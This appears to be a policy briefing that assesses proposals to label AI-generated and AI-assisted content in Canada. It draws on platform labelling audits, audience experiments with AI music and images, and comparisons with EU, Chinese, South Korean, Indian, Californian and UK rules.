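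People do not reliably recognize AI-generated content on their own. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, three researchers with experience of AI content examined 500 posts and found no clear signs of AI in five that had an AI label from the platform or creator.

A musician whose work is falsely labelled as AI could lose listeners who avoid AI music, so being able to contest the label matters. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a review of platforms' policies, found that only Pinterest and Vimeo had an appeal process for human work they had mislabelled as AI. YouTube introduced an internal detection system in May 2026 and lets creators remove the labels it applies, but not labels based on more reliable signals. This protects human creators, but it also lets dishonest ones remove correct labels.

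### How often do platforms label marked content?

A surviving mark helps audiences only if a platform checks for it and displays the result. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms in late 2025. The platforms correctly labeled only 169 of them, about a third. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools.

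Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. Whether a post got a label depended on the AI tool, the platform and the device used for the upload. This was partly because companies read different kinds of metadata. Meta AI marks images with a simple "Digital Source Type" entry from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for news media. Instagram recognized some of those images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, according to IPTC.

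The September 2026 test by Rijsbosch and colleagues used more tools but fewer files. They used ten popular AI tools to generate 17 images and videos of a person walking down a street, then posted them from new accounts without declaring them as AI. After 24 hours, the four platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Fifteen of the 17 files carried a mark that software could read, so missing marks explain few of the failures. All four platforms labelled the files from Google's Gemini, but only TikTok labelled any from the video generator Kling.

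| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| TikTok | about a third | 59% |
| YouTube | about half | 63% |
| LinkedIn | 67% | – |
| Pinterest | 67% | – |
| X | – | 41% |

The two columns are not strictly comparable because the tools and numbers of files differ, and one or two files can noticeably shift the September percentages. Still, Instagram's increase looks too large to be due to chance. Platforms can evidently read many of these marks when they choose to.

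Platforms label ordinary posts less often than test uploads. Rijsbosch and colleagues also searched the four platforms for subjects such as floods, war and politicians, and identified 43 fakes that viewers could take for genuine recordings. Only 14 of them, or 33%, had a platform label. The sample is small, and the researchers probably missed the most convincing fakes. An earlier audit, by the non-profit AI Forensics in 2025, found labels on about half of the AI content in TikTok's search results and 23% of that in Instagram's, although the Instagram figure is based on only 13 posts.

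Creators had applied roughly 40% of the AI labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found on Instagram and TikTok, so honest declaration already accounts for much of the labelling. On Instagram, 40% of the labels were hard to see because they appeared only in the post's description, which takes at least one click to open. Those labels would probably not meet the committee's demand for a label that the public can see.

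### Models that anyone can download

The methods described so far depend on a company running the model for its users. When someone uses ChatGPT or Gemini, the request goes to the company's computers, and the company can mark the result before sending it back. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the model itself, and people run it on their own machines. The software that adds a C2PA record or a watermark is usually separate from the model, so users can leave it out.

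Developers could try to train the watermark into the model itself, so that its output carries the mark without extra software, but they cannot control what users do to a model after downloading it. According to *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025), giving users the company's own marking software instead would weaken the watermark's security, which is why the companies whose systems the paper covers let only trusted parties add or detect marks.

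Most people who use open-weight models don't want to deceive anyone. Researchers and small studios use them for privacy or to save money, and many would presumably add a mark if the law and their software made it easy. But some people want to pass off a synthetic song as a band's, or a fake video as news. To catch them, platforms would have to fall back on detectors, which produce false alarms, or on complaints from the public.

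### Which labels depend on honesty?

Current technology can deliver a useful part of Recommendation 3. When a user posts an unaltered image, video or recording from a large commercial AI service, the platform can usually find the service's mark and add a visible label automatically. The main obstacle is that platforms don't all read the same marks. A common standard and regular audits could help. Publishers, broadcasters and public institutions may not need detection for their own productions, because they can ask their staff and suppliers how the work was made and keep records.

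Recommendation 3's goal of labelling all AI-generated content is not achievable. Short texts, rewritten articles, files that have lost their marks and the output of open-weight models that do not add marks will go unlabelled unless the person responsible declares them. Platforms also cannot treat the absence of a mark as proof that a human made something.

A mark also cannot reliably show that content is "fully synthetic". If a songwriter writes the lyrics and a service generates the music and singing, the watermark in the recording may be the same as in a song made from a one-line prompt. The audience would learn that AI produced the sound, which is probably worth knowing. But only the songwriter can say who wrote the words, and the choice between the two recommendations may depend on that. The Government of Canada notes that Meta had a similar problem when its early labels flagged pictures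 that people had only retouched. Meta changed how it applied the policy after complaints that the label was too broad to mean anything.

C2PA can already support artists who want to disclose how they used AI, as long as their software records each step and platforms preserve the record. That would satisfy the weaker reading of Recommendation 4, in which the framework only enables disclosure. If the committee wanted every AI-assisted work to carry a label, the government would have to rely on creators' declarations, perhaps with penalties for false ones. Those penalties would be hard to enforce, because if a creator used AI for a first draft and then rewrote it, the finished work may show no trace of AI.

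## What do labels change for audiences and artists?

The committee expected labels to maintain public trust, help people make informed choices and protect "the value of human creative work". These are predictions about how audiences will react, so researchers can test them. Most experiments so far have used news articles and social media posts, and far fewer have used songs or books.

### Synthetic music and books on the market

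A label could have made a difference for The Velvet Sundown, the invented band that Anctil described to the committee, because presumably few of its listeners were looking for AI music. Its songs appeared in Spotify's Discover Weekly feeds and on other playlists with hundreds of thousands of followers, according to Michigan Public (2025). The Star's *Are you listening to bots?* (2025) reported that the band had a million monthly listeners before its synthetic origins became public.

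Hardly any AI tracks find such an audience. The streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days, according to its announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). These tracks account for only 1% to 3% of its streams, and the company found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. At that rate, genuine listening to AI music would be less than half a percent of all streams. The share may be higher on other services, because Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations.

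Patrick Rogers of Music Canada told the Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage that some music exists only so that people or programs can pretend to listen to it, a fraud that diverts money from the pool that pays rights holders. A visible label would not reduce this fraud, since bots play the track regardless. The detection used to apply the label helps when combined with a rule like Deezer's, which withholds royalties from manipulated streams.

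There is much less evidence about books. John Illingworth told the committee that some of the supposed biographies of Mark Carney on Amazon were selling and others were not. Sales alone do not show that buyers felt cheated. But a book is in one way a better candidate for a label than a song, because buyers pay for each book separately.

### The forecast that creators could lose 24% of their revenue

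Véronique Guèvremont cited the 24% figure to the committee. It comes from a study that the International Confederation of Societies of Authors and Composers (CISAC), whose member societies collect royalties for creators, commissioned from the consulting firm PMP Strategy. CISAC's *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (2024) used the results to call for stronger creators' rights and transparency rules. The figure is 24% for music, 21% for film and television, and 56% for people who translate and adapt dialogue for dubbing and subtitles.

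The method appears in CISAC's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024). For music, the consultants:

1. divided the royalties that the societies collect into segments, such as streaming;
2. took each segment's revenue in 2023 and projected it to 2028 as if generative AI did not exist;
3. estimated a "cannibalisation rate" for each segment, the share of that revenue that AI output would take from human work;
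4. added up the losses.

Suppose a segment would bring in €100 million in 2028 without AI. If the consultants expected AI to replace 30% of it, they would count €30 million as lost. The 24% loss is therefore measured against what creators would earn in 2028 without AI, so they could lose 24% and still earn as much as they did in 2023.

The forecast depends almost entirely on the third step, for which there was little hard data. The consultants drew on market figures, workshops and about 50 industry interviews held between July and September 2024. They built and checked their assumptions with CISAC and the royalty societies, which had a stake in the result. The forecast could still be right, but it is closer to organized expert opinion than to a measurement.

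CISAC projected that AI music would account for about 20% of streaming platforms' revenues by 2028. With two years to go, it accounts for 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, far below that share, and most of those streams are apparently fake. The forecast looks more plausible for music libraries, which sell background tracks to video producers and shops. CISAC expected AI to take about 60% of revenues there. Labels would probably not help composers much in that market, because customers often want something cheap and suitable and may already know that a machine made it.

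### Can people recognize AI work without a label?

Listeners need labels to make an informed choice if they can't hear whether music is AI-generated. The best-known evidence that they can't is a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, including Canada, that the polling firm Ipsos ran for Deezer. In the blind test, 97% "couldn't tell the difference" between AI and human music, according to Deezer (2025).

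That number is less informative than it sounds. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) explains that participants heard three rock samples, two from AI and one from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. They had to classify all three correctly to pass. The Verge pointed out in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* that someone who got two right still counted among the 97%. A person flipping a coin for each track would pass 12.5% of the time, so a 3% pass rate is worse than guessing. Many participants probably took the AI tracks for human ones, or the old recording for AI. But three clips are too few to say much about music in general.

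A more careful experiment, reported in *Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025), paired songs by independent musicians with songs that people had made with the AI service Suno and posted on Reddit. The analysis included 308 listeners who had passed an attention check and knew none of the songs. When the songs were paired at random, listeners who picked one as AI were right 53% of the time, no better than chance. When the two songs were very similar, they were right 66% of the time, perhaps because an odd voice is easier to notice when the style is the same. Listeners who had played an instrument for many years did better.

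Even these figures slightly overstate how well listeners could identify the AI song, because they leave out the 43% of answers in which listeners said that both songs were AI, that neither was, or that they couldn't tell. With those answers included, listeners were right only about a third of the time. Someone using a streaming service also hears one song at a time, with no human version to compare it with.

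How well people recognize AI-generated images depends heavily on which images the researchers choose. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people averaged 54% when sorting photographs from AI pictures selected to be difficult. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that 1,667 participants recognized about 85% of both the real and the AI faces. They did worse on ChatGPT's portraits (80%) than on those from Google's Imagen 3 (89%). *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) describes a large cross-country study in which people often performed at or below chance on text, images and audio.

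*Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) mentions an experiment in which three kinds of training all improved people's accuracy at identifying synthetic faces. But in this research, accuracy has generally fallen towards chance as the generators improve, so the case for labels as a source of information is strong. It is less clear whether people use that information well.

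### Labels and belief in false claims

In the most useful experiment on this point, reported in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union each saw 24 social media posts. Half the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made ones, and within each kind, half made a true claim and half a false one. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels on all the AI images, and another saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts.

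Labels slightly helped participants reject false claims paired with AI images, the posts that worry legislators most. Participants correctly rejected these claims 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it had none. The gain was small partly because most people already doubted these posts.

The labels also made people less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with genuine photographs. Höltervennhoff and colleagues concluded that participants took the label as a sign that a claim was false, and its absence as a sign that it was true. Overall, the groups with labels were very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They scored 0.41, against 0.47 for the group without labels, on a scale where zero means no ability to tell the difference. The gap between the groups only just reached statistical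 significance, so the safer conclusion is that labels brought no overall improvement.

Psychologists had already found a similar "implied truth effect" with fact-checking labels, in which readers assume that a post without a warning has passed a check. For AI labels, the risk depends on how many AI posts go unlabelled. In the September 2026 audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, platforms had labelled only a third of the realistic fakes the researchers found, so Canadians who relied on labels would often miss fakes. No comparable test exists for music, but an unlabelled AI song could plausibly gain credibility in the same way.

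### Labels, persuasion and trust in news

A label can make an article seem less accurate without changing what readers think about its subject. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed a nationally representative sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income that looked like a BBC page. About half saw a version that ended with a notice that ChatGPT had generated the report. Those readers rated it 0.163 points less accurate on a five-point scale and were less interested in learning more about the policy. The notice did not significantly change their support for the policy or their general worry about misinformation.

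The survey dates from mid-2024, when many people in Britain knew little about generative AI. Readers who first got a short explanation of the technology reacted less to the label. AI has become far more familiar since the survey, so the label's effect may have shrunk.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that messages about public policies moved readers' views by an average of 9.74 percentage points, with no significant difference between messages labelled as written by AI, labelled as written by a human or left unlabelled. Nearly all the participants who saw a label (94.6%) believed it, but the messages still persuaded them. Some older studies found that people judged the same argument less persuasive with an AI label, especially when the alternative was a human expert, according to *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024). On this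 evidence, labels are a weak defence against AI propaganda.

*What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) reports that in a Trusting News survey of more than 6,000 people, 93.8% of news readers wanted journalists to disclose their use of AI. But readers tend to trust a story less when outlets do disclose it. Research by Li and Lu, summarized in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), suggests that readers respond better when a news outlet says it generated an image to protect someone's privacy than when it says it did so to save money. Even so, they trusted the outlet less than if it had used a photograph.

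Labels work against the committee's aim of maintaining public trust if that means trust in each labelled item. But the aim could also be for audiences to feel confident that they aren't being fooled. Labels may help with that in the long run, though experiments that last a few minutes cannot show it.

### Do labels raise the value of human work?

The evidence is more favourable on this aim. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews many experiments in which people judged the same work under different labels. When people believed a machine had made a painting, they liked it less and rated it lower for beauty, profundity and worth, even when they said they couldn't tell the AI works from the human ones. Studies of music found similar effects. People seem to value the effort behind a work and its connection to a person, and they can't respond to either unless they know who made it.

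The monetary value of this is harder to estimate. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work, but they didn't have to spend any money. Buyers of paintings or books could act on such a preference fairly easily. Streaming subscribers usually pay the same fee whatever they play, so a label helps human musicians only if it changes what people listen to.

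AI tracks now account for 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, so human artists there would gain at most that share if every listener gave up AI music, and much less once fake streams are excluded. The gain would be larger if AI music became as popular as CISAC expects. Labels may therefore be more useful for preventing possible future losses than for reversing current ones.

### The penalty for honesty

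Recommendation 4 would have artists disclose smaller uses of AI too, and they have some reason to be nervous. Audiences tend to see work as less valuable and less authentic when a label says AI edited it or generated all of it, according to *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* People can also think less of someone for using AI. Research cited in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) found that people regard employees who get help from AI as less competent, less motivated and less hireable than those who get help from a colleague.

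Schilke and Reimann argue that people trust a human who discloses AI use less than an AI system that does the same task alone, because shared work makes it unclear who is responsible. If that held for music, a songwriter who declared an AI backing track might do worse than a fully synthetic band. But this has not been shown for music, and it seems less convincing where audiences care about the artist as a person.

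There is also good evidence that the penalty can disappear. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) tested reviewers of computer code in a setting where nearly everyone is comfortable with AI, and found no penalty when programmers disclosed using it. The notice named the human as the author and the AI as a tool. An earlier study by Gai and colleagues found a penalty among code reviewers overall, but essentially none among those who had adopted AI themselves. Still, artists probably can't count on the same tolerance soon, because music fans may care how a song was made, while programmers judge whether code works.

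*What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (2025) describes writers who hide their use of AI because they expect readers to think less of them. It notes that even rules with penalties don't always get writers to disclose AI use when they believe nobody can detect it, and they are often right that nobody can. Systematic labelling of AI-assisted work could therefore hurt artists who are honest about using AI, while less honest competitors pass off their work as purely human. This objection is stronger against a mandatory version of Recommendation 4 than against Recommendation 3, because under Recommendation 3 the platform can often find a mark in the file without relying on anyone to disclose AI use.

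### "AI-generated", "AI-assisted" or "altered"?

The label's wording affects how large that penalty is. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), Altay and Gilardi tested the label "AI-generated" on news headlines in the United States and Britain. People distrusted labelled headlines even when they were true or when a human had written them, because they assumed that AI had produced the entire article. A newspaper that put this label on a reporter's story after an AI tool had tidied the grammar would mislead readers about how the story was made.

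The committee was right to want a separate label for AI-assisted work, because it shows the audience that a person was involved. But "AI-assisted" covers everything from noise reduction to a generated chorus, and listeners care about that difference. In the 2026 edition of the *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), 45% found it acceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to produce, mix or master tracks, while 54% found it unacceptable for the artist to create a full track with little human involvement. Specific labels such as "AI-generated vocals" would show how AI was used more clearly than "AI-generated" or "AI-assisted", and would probably also be fairer to artists who used AI only for the mix.

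"Altered" has a different problem, since it could describe any edited photograph and does not mention AI. The closest term in the experiments is "manipulated". Epstein and colleagues, whose work Höltervennhoff and colleagues summarize, found that people correctly connected "AI generated" and "AI manipulated" with AI content, but took "manipulated" and "deepfake" to mean that someone intended to mislead them. "Altered" sounds milder, but it might still make viewers suspicious of a film that merely makes an actor look younger, the kind of use the studios wanted to exempt.

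Audiences sometimes need a warning. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, compared labels that describe how an image was made with labels that warn it may mislead. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but according to *Unspectacular Feed*, a plain AI label had little effect on people's intention to engage with a post. Labels that mentioned the potential harm did more to discourage sharing. All the images in that experiment were both AI-generated and misleading, so it does not show how a warning would affect harmless ones.

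A single standardized label, as in Recommendation 3, would have to work for both songs and fake videos. "AI-generated" suits a song because it is accurate and fairly neutral. On a fake video of a flood, "AI-generated: this event did not happen" would be more useful, but someone would first have to check whether the flood happened.

### What listeners say and what they play

Most survey respondents want AI music labelled, as the committee does. In the 2026 Deezer survey, 80% agreed that services should label both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music, and 72% of streaming users wanted to know when a service recommends fully AI-generated music. The research company Luminate found that net interest in AI music fell from −13% to −20% between May and November 2025, as Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reported.

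Deezer has a commercial interest in this subject because it sells its detection software to other companies. Respondents can also easily say yes to a label that requires nothing of them. Their answers about behaviour were more divided. Only 41% of streaming users said they would like to filter out fully AI-generated music, and 61% said they would listen to it at least once out of curiosity.

Among the streaming users surveyed, 74% thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists. But when Deezer checked the libraries of more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% had at least one such track. Many listeners have evidently saved AI songs without knowing it, although the two groups were different people and one track is a small part of a large library. In November 2025, "Walk My Walk" by Breaking Rust, an entirely AI-made act, reached number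 one on Billboard's country digital song chart, according to DW.

Someone who saves a song without knowing its origin has not chosen AI music over human music, so such saves are not evidence that listeners don't care about the difference. To find out what labels change, a service would have to show the same songs with and without a label and compare how often people skip them. Before the end of 2026, Deezer plans to add a switch for hiding AI music from search results. The number of users who turn it on will provide a rougher test.

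## How do other governments' labelling rules work?

Several governments already require labels or hidden marks on AI-generated content. China's rules took effect in September 2025, and rules in South Korea, India, the European Union (EU) and California followed in 2026. The United Kingdom has promised proposals but does not yet require either. The EU is the most useful comparison for Canada because it has published detailed guidance on the exceptions and borderline cases that the heritage committee left open.

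### Who has to act in the EU?

The EU's rules are in Article 50 of the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. The Act distinguishes "providers", which develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, from "deployers", which use one professionally. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, and an advertising agency that makes a poster with it is a deployer.

The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them. The technique must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as technology allows, according to the text of Article 50 in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*. This duty covers nearly everything a generative system makes, including harmless content, but the public never sees the mark. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains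 that foreign companies must also comply if people in the EU use their system's output.

Deployers must tell the public about AI content in two situations:

- They publish a deepfake, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic.
- They publish AI-written or AI-altered text to inform the public on a matter of public interest, such as politics, health or consumer safety.

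People must get the notice by the time they first see or hear the content, without needing a special tool, so a deployer can't rely on the provider's hidden mark. The Commission interprets "existing" to include people and events that could plausibly exist, so a realistic video of an invented flood can be a deepfake.

Article 50 does not require platforms to label what their users post. It also exempts people who use AI privately, even if they share deepfakes on social media, unless they regularly earn money from it. A hobbyist could legally post that flood video in the EU without a notice, although the company behind the AI tool would still have to mark the file. This is a large gap if the aim is to protect audiences, because amateurs can mislead them just as easily.

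### Editing, art and the news

The EU exempts "standard editing" from the hidden mark. *EU AI Act* (2026), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the Act with the Commission's July 2026 guidelines, lists spellchecking, noise reduction and minor colour correction among the exempt uses. Rewriting a text so that its meaning changes and adding a person to a photograph are not exempt. The line is hard to draw in places, and Orrick's comparison lists blurring faces both as standard editing and as a substantial alteration.

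Material that stays inside a production process is also exempt. The Commission gives film production as an example, as long as the material isn't the final output. Under a similar exemption in Canada, the game developers who told the committee that they use AI for early drafts wouldn't have to label those drafts.

Deployers still have to disclose deepfakes in evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, but in a way that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". A streaming service could put the notice beside the picture, and a cinema could put it at the entrance. A notice that appears only in the end credits is too late. The lighter rule applies to satire only if it is obviously satire, so it would not cover a parody that readers mistake for news.

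The exception for text is more generous. A publisher needs no label if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds legal responsibility for publishing it. The review must cover the substance, including the facts, so correcting spelling doesn't count. PressForward's members, who answer legally for what they publish, would probably qualify if they checked AI-written stories properly. But readers can't see whether an editor did the review. Still, the exception gives publishers a reason to check AI text, which may help readers more than a label on unchecked text.

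### The four difficult cases under EU law

These rules resolve most of the cases that Recommendations 3 and 4 leave uncertain. The music service would add a hidden mark to a song generated from a short prompt. If the song imitated a known singer, whoever released it commercially would also have to tell listeners that it was AI-generated. The case of an invented band like The Velvet Sundown is less clear, but the test includes people who could plausibly exist, so the band's creator might well have had to disclose something. Orrick counts music among the arts, so a discreet notice could be enough.

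The film with the de-aged actor would probably need no notice. The Commission says special effects and technical processing in ordinary film production are unlikely to make an audience think the content is authentic. This is largely the argument the studios made to the Canadian committee.

The tool that translated the news article would have to mark its output, because translation is not exempt from marking. The newspaper could leave out the visible label if the editor had checked the translation against the facts, but not if the editor had only tidied the French.

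The audiobook in a cloned voice would probably count as a deepfake, because listeners would think the narrator had read it. The narrator's consent wouldn't change that. The publisher would need to include a notice, though a lighter one might be enough for a novel.

The EU's visible-label requirement is much narrower than Recommendation 3, and the difference is clearest for books. Recommendation 3 would require a label on every book written wholly by AI. The EU guidelines don't cover AI-written novels and poems. The supposed biographies of Mark Carney that publishers complained about would probably need a label under the EU rules, because a prime minister's life is a matter of public interest, but not if a person had reviewed the text and taken responsibility for it.

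### The EU's code of practice

A voluntary code of practice, drafted by independent experts, specifies which marks to use, a detail Article 50 leaves open. The European Commission released the final version on 10 June 2026, according to its *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Companies that sign the code can rely on it to show that they comply, while others have to prove that their own methods are adequate.

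The code requires images, audio and video to carry both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Text copied from a chat window needs only a watermark. Passages under 200 tokens need no marking, which is sensible because short passages provide only weak statistical evidence of a watermark. Developers must also offer a free detection tool, though for now they may limit access to the text tool to experts such as researchers and fact-checkers.

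Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, explains that signatories to the code agree to make their marks as hard to remove as they can and to test them before releasing a system. By 2 February 2027, they also need a way to detect marks across different companies. This could be the most important part of the code, because platforms' failure to read each other's marks has been the main obstacle to automatic labels.

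The EU offers three free icons for the visible notice. "AI GENERATED" is for content with no human-created elements and no human editorial control apart from prompting. "AI MODIFIED" is for human work partly changed with AI, and a plain "AI" icon covers any AI involvement. In user tests, people understood the versions with words much better. The icon must appear at the start of a video, after interruptions and at regular intervals. Audio needs a short spoken notice at the beginning.

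For the first EU icon, typing a prompt doesn't count as a human contribution. The committee set no such threshold. The threshold also matters less in the EU, because a deepfake needs a visible notice whichever icon applies. A producer who recorded a guitar part over a generated song could escape the visible label under the committee's proposal, but would only change the icon in the EU.

By 18 November 2026, 266 organizations had signed the EU code of practice on transparency, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere (European Commission, 2026). The music generator Suno and the image generator Midjourney were not on the list, but Article 50 still applies to them if people in the EU use their output. Meta signed only the part for developers. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch (2026) presented the decision as part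 of the company's existing work on labels. Meta also warned that a growing number of different labels could end up "overwhelming people" (PPC Land, 2026). Meta has an interest in lighter rules, but its point is fair, and a separate Canadian label would add to the number.

### When the EU rules began, and the penalties

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. For AI systems already on the market by then, the EU postponed the marking duty to 2 December. The postponement did not cover the visible notices for deepfakes and public-interest text. Nobody has to label content made before August.

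National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products comply with EU law, do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office supervises some systems, including those whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, with allowances for smaller firms.

### China puts duties on everyone in the chain

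China's rules are the closest to Recommendation 3. Four government agencies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued them in March 2025, and they cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, according to Technology's Legal Edge (2025). The rules were partly a response to concerns about deception. Before they took effect, fake videos in the voice of Lei Jun, founder of the electronics company Xiaomi, had drawn more than 120 million views, according to Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*.

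Companies that generate content must add an "explicit" label that people can notice and an "implicit" one in the file's metadata. The explicit label is compulsory for the types of service that an earlier regulation listed as likely to confuse the public, including chatbots, synthetic voices and face-swapping tools. A mandatory national standard sets the format, allowing the letters "AI" in text or superscript, a spoken notice or a sound rhythm (Loeb & Loeb, 2025). The rhythm is Morse code for "AI" and is one way a "visible" label could work on the radio.

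People who post AI content have to declare it and use the platform's labelling tool. Platforms have to check the metadata and display a notice. If a platform finds no metadata but the user declares AI, the notice labels the content as possibly AI-generated. If the platform only detects signs of AI, the notice labels it as suspected AI-generated. This grading is useful because a detection result shouldn't look as certain as a signed record.

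The rules also ban people from maliciously deleting, forging or hiding the labels, and from supplying tools for doing so, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content* (2025). But an AI company may give a user a copy without the visible label if the user asks for one and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The company must then keep a record of the request for at least six months. Canada would have to consider the privacy risks of such records.

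China's internet, telecommunications, police and broadcasting authorities handle violations of the labelling rules under existing laws, as the rules don't set their own scale of fines.

### South Korea, India and California

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 31 requires companies that offer generative AI products or services to label the output. Users must be able to recognize the label clearly on realistic fake sound, images or video. For other output, a machine-readable mark can be enough if the company also tells the user that AI made it. Artistic works get a lighter notice, as in the EU. Because the duty falls on providers, a film studio that only uses an AI service generally doesn't have to label its film. The science ministry can order a company to correct a violation, and fines go up to 30 million won, or roughly C$30,000. The ministry has said it will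 not impose fines for at least the first year.

India changed its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026, effective 20 February. They apply to audio and visual content that depicts a person or event and that people would probably take for genuine. Services that let people make such content must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata. Large social media platforms must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label synthetic uploads. The government dropped a proposal that the label cover at least 10% of the picture. Text and routine editing are exempt. A platform that knowingly ignores the rules can lose its legal protection against liability for what users post, which could cost a large platform more than a fixed fine.

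California relies mostly on hidden marks. Its AI Transparency Act applies to developers of generative systems with more than a million monthly users. They must put hidden provenance data in AI-generated images, video and audio, provide a free detection tool, and offer users an optional visible label. A 2025 amendment moved the start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026. From 1 January 2027, it also requires large online platforms to look for provenance data and let users see it, and bars sites that host AI models for download from knowingly offering generative systems that leave out the required marks. This could reduce the number of such open-weight models on large sites, but not on people's own computers. The state's attorney general and local government lawyers can seek US$5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

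### The United Kingdom is still waiting for proposals

Britain has no legal requirement to label AI content, as RPC's *UK government publishes research briefing into labelling of GenAI content* (2026) notes. On 18 March 2026, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, promised a taskforce to propose "best practice" for labels, with an interim report in the autumn (Kendall, 2026). That wording suggests voluntary guidance, at least at first. The industry association techUK (2026) described the content at issue as "created or augmented by AI", which would include the AI-assisted work in Recommendation 4.

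Progress has been slow. In an answer to Parliament on 8 June, the junior minister Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, still wrote of the taskforce in the future tense. On 13 October, Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the British Parliament's culture committee, asked what progress the government had made in setting it up and whether the interim report was still due that autumn. In her letter, the UK House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she requested a reply by 30 October. The government appears not to have published a reply or the interim report by early December.

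At seven events the British government held for a consultation on life online, young people's most consistent practical demand was mandatory labels on AI content. The government's response, published in August, does not mention labels, according to Sam Illingworth (2026), in *The UK Government Asked 14,000 Children About AI. It Ignored Their Answer*. The government may be leaving the subject to the taskforce, although it didn't say so.

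### Are companies complying?

It is too early to judge the EU's rules because the marking duty has applied to older systems for only a few days. OpenAI's decision to watermark text in the EU is one early sign of a response.

In the September test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, most of the files carried a mark, but platforms left many of the uploads unlabelled. The missing labels reflect the design of Article 50 more than violations of it, because Article 50 does not require platforms to label users' posts. The sample was small and came from popular tools, which are probably more likely than obscure ones to add marks.

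In the first days of China's labelling rules, Caixin Global (2025) reported that large companies, including the AI developers DeepSeek and Zhipu and the platforms Douyin and Xiaohongshu, had introduced measures such as watermarks, disclaimers and detection tools. Text copied from Zhipu's chatbot, for example, came with a disclaimer. This reporting doesn't measure how much AI content still circulates without a label.

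Some platforms may not read the metadata that the Chinese standard prescribes. This could explain why only TikTok labelled any files from the Chinese video generator Kling in the September test, though the test did not establish the cause. If this was the cause, a purely Canadian format would be a mistake, because platforms might not read it either.

### Is the committee's wording broader?

The table compares the recommendations with the rules in force. The United Kingdom is missing because it has no labelling duty.

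| | Visible or hidden? | Who must act? | Which content? | AI-assisted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations 3 and 4 | Visible if fully AI-generated; possibly hidden if AI-assisted | Left to future guidelines | All, in "all relevant sectors" | Separate framework, perhaps voluntary |
| EU | Both | Developers add hidden marks; professional users add visible notices | Hidden marks on nearly all; visible notices on deepfakes and some text | Covered, except for standard editing |
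| China | Both | AI services, platforms and people who post | Hidden marks on all; visible labels where the public could be confused | No separate category |
| South Korea | Visible for realistic fakes; either for other output | Companies offering AI services | All generative output | No separate category |
| India | Both | AI tools and large platforms | Realistic audio and visual content | Covered if it looks real; routine editing exempt |
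| California | Hidden; visible if the user wants it | Large developers; platforms from 2027 | Images, video and audio | Users can add a visible label to altered files |

Recommendation 3 would be broader than any of these rules if the government took "all" literally. The other governments either limit the visible label to content that might mislead people or allow a hidden mark for the rest. China comes closest, but users there can still obtain a file without the visible label. The committee proposed no exceptions for art, private use or editorial review, all of which the EU allows in some form. A recommendation is less detailed than a law, so the government could add exceptions when drafting one. Those exceptions would determine whether the law targeted deception or required general disclosure of how people make content.

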